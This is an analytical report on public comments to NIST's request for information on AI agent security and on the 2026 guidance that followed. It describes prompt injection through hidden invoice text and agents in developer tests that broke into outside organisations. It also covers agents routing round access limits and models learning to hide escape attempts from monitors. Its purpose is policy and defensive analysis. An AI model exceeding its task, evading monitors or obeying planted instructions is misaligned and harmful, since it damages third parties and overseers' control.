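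Hayum and colleagues want CAISI to stress-test networks of agents and study how failures, collusion and malicious instructions spread. Mallah wants a limit on how many agents an agent can create without a person's approval. He concedes that nobody has a validated way to detect harmful coordination as it emerges. This partly justifies leaving the question off the priority list, since few respondents could have answered it with data. But a limit on new agents needs no such method, because ordinary software can count them.

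### People who never chose the agent

Failures in a network of agents can hurt people who do not use any of them. As a warning, Hayum and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped wipe nearly $1 trillion off the US stock market in 15 minutes. Many shareholders had no say in how the trading programs worked.

The notice does not exclude such people. Question 4(c) covers an agent's dealings with "humans who are not using the AI agent system directly", but it is not one of the nine priorities. The harder matter is which harms to them count as security failures. A hospital's patients illustrate the difference:

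| What happens to the patient | Is it a security failure under the notice? |
|---|---|
| An attacker makes the agent reveal her medical records. | Yes, a loss of confidentiality |
| The agent misreads a request and deletes her appointment. | Yes, a loss of integrity |
| The agent gives her a later appointment because she needs an interpreter and her visit will take longer. | Probably not, because the records are accurate, private and available |

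The third patient may have the most serious complaint, but better security would not help her.

FLI, CNAS and the CRA mostly asked for ways to help outsiders recognise an agent and hold someone responsible for it. None of them asked CAISI to take on complaints like hers. Greenstadt and colleagues say that people currently cannot verify whether they are dealing with an agent, and want research on building that verification into agent systems. Like the identity organisations, Mallah wants an agent to carry proof of who controls it and what it may do. Hayum and colleagues point out that online shops and social media sites are "acted upon by agents rather than hosting them", and ask CAISI to explore whether those businesses could report incidents too.

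Proof of an agent's identity would help a patient complain to the right hospital. It would do less against a criminal who runs an agent on his own computer, because he can change its software and lie about what it is. Hayum and colleagues accept this limit and expect other agents to be cautious with any that cannot be verified.

CAISI had good reasons to leave fairness and similar harms to others. Discrimination law already applies to hospitals, and an engineer testing for prompt injection has no special ability to judge which patients should be seen first. CAISI is also small, and its 24 questions were already difficult. But CAISI chose this limit, since the law it cited allows NIST to work on trustworthy AI more generally. If CAISI writes a security guideline for agents, it should state that an agent can meet the guideline and still treat people badly. Otherwise a hospital may present a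 security review as proof that its agent is safe for patients.

### Stalled adoption or a serious breach

Hayum and colleagues at CNAS base their argument for better guidance on trust. Companies have to trust ordinary software to follow instructions, but with an agent they also have to trust its judgement. Hayum and colleagues say that the field lacks mature frameworks for this. They predict that without such frameworks, either excessive caution will stall adoption or adoption will continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

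Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement among commenters that security concerns were holding back adoption of AI agents. Yet OpenClaw, an assistant that Hayum and colleagues say was popularised in late January 2026, quickly became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever. The CNAS authors call such agents often insecure and unreliable. According to figures cited by FDD, 824 of about 10,700 add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace, or nearly 8%, were malicious in February.

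This only partly fits the prediction by Hayum and colleagues. They expected more caution where strangers can influence what an agent reads, but OpenClaw spread quickly in those conditions. Adoption may depend more on who bears the loss. An enthusiast can install an assistant in an evening and risk mainly his own files, while a hospital has to consult its lawyers and answer to its patients. Adoption can therefore, for a long time, stall among institutions like hospitals while growing unchecked among enthusiasts.

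The later events of 2026 do not settle the argument either. The voluntary practices on incidents that federal agencies issued in October concerned developers' own work, whereas the CNAS argument was mainly about organisations that adopt agents. The CNAS prediction also lacks a deadline and a definition of a "serious" breach, so it is hard to refute. Steady adoption with many small losses, as with payment card fraud, would count against it, but that pattern would take more than a year to establish.

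The modest case for guidance is that it would make breaches less common and give cautious organisations a reasonable basis for deciding which agents to use. Even a mature framework would not prevent every breach, since companies with well-established security programmes still lose data.

### Advice, incentives and duties

Most of the trade associations wanted NIST's guidance to remain voluntary. The CNAS authors largely worked within that approach, but Greenstadt and colleagues wanted stronger incentives and Mallah wanted legal duties.

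Greenstadt and colleagues complain that developers usually consider security only after designing or even releasing a product. They ask NIST to explore incentives for "security by design", in which developers plan for security from the start, but do not say what the incentives should be. They are also wary of controls on their own members, and criticise an unnamed university system that is considering "AI Risk Officers" who would have to approve AI research in advance. They argue that heavy early restrictions would stifle academic work, while too little regulation could expose the public to opaque commercial products.

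Hayum and colleagues rely partly on reputation. If every agent carried proof of who developed it, customers could avoid developers whose agents often fail. This only works if customers hear about the failures, and Mallah argues that companies have good reasons to hide them. He therefore wants mandatory "lightweight" incident reports from developers or deployers above some level of capability or scale, and a national team to handle agent incidents. He offers no data on how many incidents go unreported, though such data would be hard to collect. His threshold could also miss small companies whose agents handle large payments. A threshold based on the size of the loss would include them.

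Princeton University recommends copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects the identity of pilots and others who voluntarily report mistakes and hazards. US rules separately require aircraft operators to report accidents. Agent developers could follow the same division, with compulsory reports of serious harm and voluntary reports of near misses. People may be more willing to admit a near miss if they do not expect punishment.

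FLI also wants the authorities to make clear that existing law already holds developers and deployers liable for harm. Princeton cites a case in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. The decision does not bind American courts, and the case was simple because the airline used the chatbot to deal with its own customers. If a hospital's agent fails because of a model from one company and a badly configured tool from another, the patient will not know whom to sue from a statement that everyone involved can be liable.

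The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposes removing a legal obstacle instead of adding a duty. It says competing developers may avoid sharing information about attacks for fear of breaking antitrust law. Federal policy from 2014 already treats sharing technical threat information as generally acceptable, but it mostly describes older material such as malicious web addresses. The institute wants the policy to also cover patterns of prompt injection and signs of poisoned training data. It gives no example of a company that withheld a warning for this reason, and large developers already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum. Still, the change would take little effort and might help smaller companies without antitrust lawyers.

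NIST could carry out only some of these requests itself:

| Request | Source | What NIST could do | Who else would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable rules for human oversight | Greenstadt and colleagues | Publish them as guidance | Companies that choose to follow them |
| Keeping data on agents' behaviour for a minimum period, perhaps 30 days | Hayum and colleagues | Publish a voluntary guideline | Developers and cloud companies |
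| Minimum security for agents the government buys | Mallah | Write the technical standard | Federal purchasing officials |
| Compulsory incident reports | Mallah | Define what a report should contain | Congress or a regulator |
| Clearer antitrust rules | Competitive Enterprise Institute | Advise the antitrust agencies | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission |

This division is the best defence of the notice's limited attention to duties. CAISI cannot impose duties and relies on companies' cooperation. ANSI describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. But the commenters were entitled to raise the subject, because CAISI had asked where government collaboration was most urgent. The purchasing standard is probably the easiest of Mallah's requests to meet, since federal buyers already use NIST standards.

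### Who is missing from the record

The Technology Policy Institute's index of the docket lists no consumer, labour or civil-rights group. The Consumer Technology Association, despite its name, represents the technology industry. The closest to a consumer advocate is the California Privacy Protection Agency, a state regulator, which mainly answered the questions on assessment and wider policy.

Such groups may still have commented, since the index covers only a small share of the comments and omits those from FLI, CNAS and the CRA. It also omits the *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* from members of the Integrity Institute, a professional body for people who work on the safety of online platforms. The CRA's comment is dated 11 March, two days after the deadline, and NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions.

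If labour and patient groups were absent, CAISI did not hear from people with direct knowledge of some of the topics in its notice. It asked about the privacy problems of monitoring agents, for example, and a union could have described what happens when an employer records everything staff write to an AI office assistant. Greenstadt and colleagues did discuss workers, but mainly as experts whom companies need to check AI-written code.

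## What the government published after the comments

In May 2026, CAISI published a summary of the comments as NIST AI 800-5, the only government document that comes directly from the docket. NIST and other agencies released further guidance and plans on agents during the year, but these are much harder to connect to the comments.

### CAISI's summary of the comments

In the abstract of AI 800-5, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Amazon and Google Cloud disagreed about whether agents need a new security paradigm, but both could accept these findings.

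The abstract's phrase "widely agreed" is a judgement. The abstract doesn't give the number of comments or the share that supported each finding, so the phrase could mean 60% of respondents or 95%.

Commenters asked the government for implementation guidance, help with sharing information and promotion of standards, among other things. CAISI's summary of these requests does not commit it to any of them. The Technology Policy Institute gives examples of the information sharing commenters wanted. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities like CVE, the catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. The Agentic Futures Initiative wanted to use the existing industry groups through which competitors warn each other about attacks.

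A CVE-style database would suit bugs in an agent's scaffold, because a CVE entry normally names a product and its affected versions, so a company can look up whether it has a problem. Prompt injections would fit less well, because the same wording might work against four companies' models in March and only one of them in April, and someone would have to keep retesting it. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network also proposed extending MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS seems a better place for prompt injections because it doesn't depend on version numbers.

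NIST's web page for AI 800-5 says it was created on 18 May 2026 but gives an earlier date, 28 April, for its last update. The citation record for Riggs and colleagues also gives 18 May, so that is the better date. Staff may have prepared the page in April and entered the planned publication date as the creation date. If so, CAISI published its summary exactly ten weeks after the comment deadline.

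### How many people commented

The Technology Policy Institute wrote that the docket had received "over 80 substantive comments", but its own index lists Amazon's filing as number 0532. Regulations.gov numbers a docket's documents in order, starting with the agency's notice, so there must have been several hundred comments. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 commenters, which is compatible with the index because 0532 is only the highest number among the filings the institute listed.

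The institute selected filings it described as "noteworthy". Its index links to 75 documents, three of which are attachments to other filings. The selection omits detailed comments such as the Future of Life Institute's, so "over 80" cannot be a full count of the substantive comments.

When the institute calls a position the most common in the docket, it is describing mainly the views of large companies, trade associations and research organisations. Riggs and colleagues set out to summarise the responses as a whole, so their account is a better guide to how widely commenters shared a view, while the institute's roundup is more useful for finding out who held it.

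### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, almost three weeks before the comment period closed, so the comments cannot have prompted it. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* named responses to the request as one way to inform the Initiative, along with comments on the NCCoE's identity paper. NIST did not say which parts of the Initiative's future work the responses would affect.

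NIST's argument for the Initiative was mostly economic. Agents are useful only if they can reach outside systems and a company's own data, and companies will hesitate to grant that access if they doubt that agents are reliable. If each developer connects its agents differently, the market may also split into incompatible products.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three "pillars":

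- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also wants the United States to keep its leading position in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST tries to find and reduce the barriers that keep agents from working together. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, invests in open-source projects and their security.
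- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other. It also develops security evaluations, partly so that consumers can compare products.

Under the first pillar, NIST guidelines contribute to standards that companies will write. Anthropic had encouraged CAISI to play a similar role by advising industry-led bodies. The arrangement could produce standards faster than NIST would alone, but the companies with the most staff to send to meetings would have the most influence over the standards.

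The reference to consumer comparison may be more useful to buyers. Agent developers publish few safety results, as the AI Agent Index found, and those who do choose their own tests. The red-teaming competition that CAISI contributed to compared named models under the same conditions, but buyers would still need results for complete products, including their tools and permissions.

CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors, with a focus on agents. Anyone interested had to register by 20 March. Barriers to adoption were also the subject of question 1(c), which CAISI had left off its list of priorities in January. CAISI wanted the sessions to lead to "concrete projects" in important sectors, but NIST does not appear to have publicly credited any project to them.

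NIST promised research, guidelines and other results "in the months ahead". The design tenets for agent identity, published in October, are the clearest result in the areas the Initiative covers. They came from the NCCoE's identity project, which NIST had started 12 days before it announced the Initiative.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

Several developers lost control of their AI agents before the government published its next major document on agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases in which an agent took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed these cases between July and October.

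About half of the incidents reached an outside organisation, according to the article. Those affected included Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. The author's own tally is probably above 80, but the article does not explain how the author decided what to count. Mitiga also benefits if companies worry about such incidents.

Anthropic mainly blamed its test arrangements. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A model in that position could harm a real company while treating it as part of the exercise.

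Most of the filings had focused on outsiders tricking an agent. The summer's incidents were closer to what the Frontier Model Forum called "rogue action" and to the Future of Life Institute's warning about agents as insiders. They are stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments the institute cited in March, because real organisations suffered the consequences. But developers often test unreleased models with fewer safeguards and unusually demanding tasks, so the incidents do not show how often an ordinary AI office assistant would do the same.

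### Ten practices for developers

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing this kind of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents. CISA described a narrower scope, particularly unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

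The practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Much of the advice would be familiar to any security team. Developers should restrict what an agent can reach, watch what it does, be able to stop it quickly and keep enough evidence to find out what happened. Senior leaders should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before work starts or resumes.

In advice more specific to agents, the agencies tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams, who normally worry about outsiders finding an open port or a forgotten password, also have to assume that the program they are running will look for one.

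Developers also have to protect the monitoring itself. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, reports that agents should have no access to the monitoring process or its logs. If one AI model monitors another, developers should treat the monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. After an incident, both people and models from a different family should check the important facts. The competition found that attacks often transfer between models, which supports this advice but also means that using a different family is only a partial safeguard.

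Recovery is especially difficult when the incident happens during training. If a model gets a high score by breaking out of its test environment and the developer leaves the score in place, training will reinforce the escape. If the developer instead penalises whatever the monitor caught, the model may learn to hide the next attempt, as happened in the OpenAI research that the Center for a New American Security cited. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which avoids both outcomes. They are right to raise the problem, but their recommendation does not give developers a reliable way to solve it.

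The *National Law Review* article predicts that lawyers and insurers will use the practices as a benchmark, although they are voluntary and the agencies say they are not legal guidance. It also points out that following them may conflict with a company's privacy promises. Preserving a model's weights, reasoning and rejected actions may help an investigation, but those records may contain personal information the company has promised to delete. The author belongs to a NIST consortium task force and her firm advises companies on such questions, but the conflict between preserving and deleting records is real.

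### When an authorised agent causes harm

Anthropic and Microsoft had told CAISI in March that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The Technology Policy Institute identifies these as the definitions in FISMA, the law on federal agencies' information security, and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to incidents.

Both define an incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". An event also counts if it breaks, or imminently threatens to break, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy. An agent with valid credentials and broad permissions may do serious damage that doesn't clearly meet the first condition. Whether the damage meets the second depends on what rules the agent's operator has written down.

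In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a new category, the "SI control incident". It occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. The agencies explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A single event can be both kinds of incident.

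The word "implicit" does the most to address Anthropic and Microsoft's objection. For example, an operator that gives an agent a company payment card to buy train tickets doesn't need to write a rule against buying shares with it. But the word can also lead to disputes, because after an expensive mistake an operator could claim to have had an implicit policy that neither the agent's developer nor the operator's own staff knew about.

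The agencies have not ruled on the examples that Anthropic gave CAISI. Applied to those examples and two others, the wording of the definitions seems to give these results:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent without email access sends a message by editing a calendar invitation. | Perhaps, if it breaks a written policy | Probably, if the message is significant |
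| An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from files it may read. | Doubtful | Yes, if the operator meant to protect the salaries and not just the system |
| An agent misreads a request and deletes too many emails. | Doubtful, because the user let it delete emails | Doubtful, because it did not get around any limit |
| An agent breaks into another company during a test, without instructions to do so. | Yes | Yes |
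| Hidden text in an invoice makes an agent pay a criminal. | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |

The new category helps with two of Anthropic's three examples but probably not with the deleted emails, which may be the kind of mistake office workers see most often. The agencies could have broadened "uninstructed" to include every action the user did not intend, but then developers would have to treat ordinary misunderstandings as control incidents.

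The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked CAISI to standardise near-miss reports, including reports of blocked attempts. The October definition is narrower because it would not normally cover a prompt injection attempt that a fixed rule blocks. The agencies left severity scoring to future work, so two developers could still disagree about whether the same action was "significant".

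### Why prompt injection mostly falls outside

NIST, NSA and CISA describe an agent system almost exactly as the January notice did, but add that it may contain several agents and the software that coordinates them. The shared wording shows that CAISI reused its own text. Because CAISI wrote that text before anyone could comment, the overlap is not evidence that comments influenced the practices.

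The two documents cover different dangers, however. In a footnote, the agencies classify actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as "instructed", because an adversary directed them, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This excludes most of the first two classes of risk in the notice and keeps the third, in which a model that nobody has tampered with causes the harm.

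The separation is useful because the two kinds of incident need different responses. If a hidden line in an email hijacked the agent, investigators need to find the email, warn other recipients and look for the attacker. If the agent exceeded its task on its own, they need to examine its training and the limits placed on it. Security teams already have procedures for dealing with attackers, but agents that exceed their tasks are a newer problem for them.

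A company may not know which problem it has until long after it has to respond, so its first response should not depend on how it will eventually classify the event. For example, if staff see that an agent has sent $40,000 to an unfamiliar account, they should stop the agent and try to recover the money whether or not they have found a hidden instruction.

Some incidents will belong in both categories. An attacker's email might tell an agent to find a confidential report, and the agent might then use an administrator's password that nobody had mentioned. The agencies wrote "primary cause", which leaves room for investigators to treat the use of the password as a failure of control.

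Misconfigured tests are harder to classify. If a tester tells an agent to break into a simulated company and it breaks into a real one, the agent has carried out the attack it was told to make, but on a target the tester never intended. The agencies may have meant to include such cases, since they list the exploitation of weaknesses introduced by human error as a possible control incident, but "uninstructed" describes these cases poorly.

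The Technology Policy Institute found that indirect prompt injection ranked first among threats to agents in the filings it studied. The agencies largely set that threat aside in their main document on agent incidents. This suggests they were responding more to the summer's events than to the prevailing view in the docket.

### What affected third parties receive

The TechRadar article objects that the October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of the victims it lists was doing either. It adds that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the scaffold, the host computer and the network, but not credentials and identity systems, where an affected company might find records that the agent could not have altered.

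Under the practices, developers should notify organisations whose systems an agent has compromised, even if those systems were only a step on the way to another target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' security staff, according to National Law Review. NIST, NSA and CISA also want developers to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so an affected company depends on the developer's willingness to follow them unless a law or contract requires notification.

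Delay can make notification much less useful. The TechRadar article says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they would have six days to save the earliest evidence if notified after 84 days, and would already have lost it after four months.

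The article's complaint about identity is less convincing. Developers who follow the practices would limit an agent's access and revoke any credentials it had obtained. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the document also refers to separate federal guidance on protecting identity tokens. Only the affected company, not the developer, can cancel its passwords, so the government has good reason to write instructions for such companies as well.

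According to The Vanguard USA, a bill before the Senate would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, which is much shorter than the delays described above. But the bill would cover only those suppliers, and a report to the Pentagon might not reach a small company whose server an agent had damaged.

### Where the October practices came from

According to ExecutiveGov, the sources NIST has named for the practices include its existing guidance on incidents, CAISI's experience of testing advanced models, and feedback from a NIST consortium group that works on monitoring and containing agents. The practices also build on a workshop that NIST held on 14 May and carry out part of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. ExecutiveGov does not list the request for information among the sources.

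A connection is still plausible. Anthropic and Microsoft made their argument about definitions seven months before the agencies published a new definition. Peter Cihon, the contact for the January notice, co-wrote AI 800-5 and co-led the opening session of the May workshop (NIST, 2026), and he almost certainly still remembered the comments.

But commenters also had other ways to reach NIST. Speakers at the workshop came from the Frontier Model Forum, CrowdStrike, Google and Amazon's cloud business, and each of these organizations or its parent company had filed comments. NIST held separate discussions there on attacks against AI systems and on incidents caused by misuse or malfunction, much the same division that the agencies drew in October. An idea in the practices could have come from a company's filing, or from the company raising it again at the workshop.

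Six months before CAISI issued its request, the Action Plan had also called for NIST to include AI in incident response. That instruction and the summer's incidents gave NIST enough reason to write the practices even if nobody had commented.

### The guidance still to come

In November, NIST published a report on the May workshop, which had drawn more than 400 people. According to ExecutiveGov, participants discussed why isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can act through several connected services, and why an incident is hard to reconstruct when the same model may respond differently the second time. They also wanted stronger contracts with suppliers, so that a company knows who must notify it and who must help.

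The report, NIST IR 8621, also contains a plan for further guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to update SP 800-61, one of the two sources of the definition that Anthropic and Microsoft criticised. The first part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

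That second part would be closer to what the two companies wanted than the October practices are. It could cover the deleted emails and would not be limited to developers' training and tests. However, NIST has not committed to writing it and has set no deadlines for any of the planned guidance. NIST also plans to examine how companies should log and trace what AI systems do, which several commenters had called underdeveloped. MeriTalk connects the plan to the workshop and the Action Plan, not the request for information, so any influence from the docket is again plausible but unstated.

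The government published general advice on securing agents in 2026, though not through CAISI. On 30 April, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026), it covers the design, development, deployment and operation of agents, as well as components from other suppliers. The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep reassessing them as threats change. *National Law Review* was therefore mistaken to call the October practices the first government effort to advise designers and deployers about the risks of agents.

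Edwards presents the April guidance as a continuation of earlier work by the NSA, CISA and their allies on AI in critical infrastructure and on data security, and does not mention CAISI's request. The agencies released the guidance before AI 800-5 appeared and less than eight weeks after the comment period closed, so the five governments would have had little time to read hundreds of American comments and agree on changes.

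CAISI does not appear to have published its own general guideline on agent security by the start of December 2026. NIST said in January that the responses would inform voluntary guidelines, but did not say when those would appear. CAISI's draft of 24 November covers evaluating how much AI adds to a person's abilities, and the October practices cover agents that exceed their instructions, mostly in developers' own tests. CAISI has not yet advised companies on threats such as a malicious invoice sent to an office assistant.
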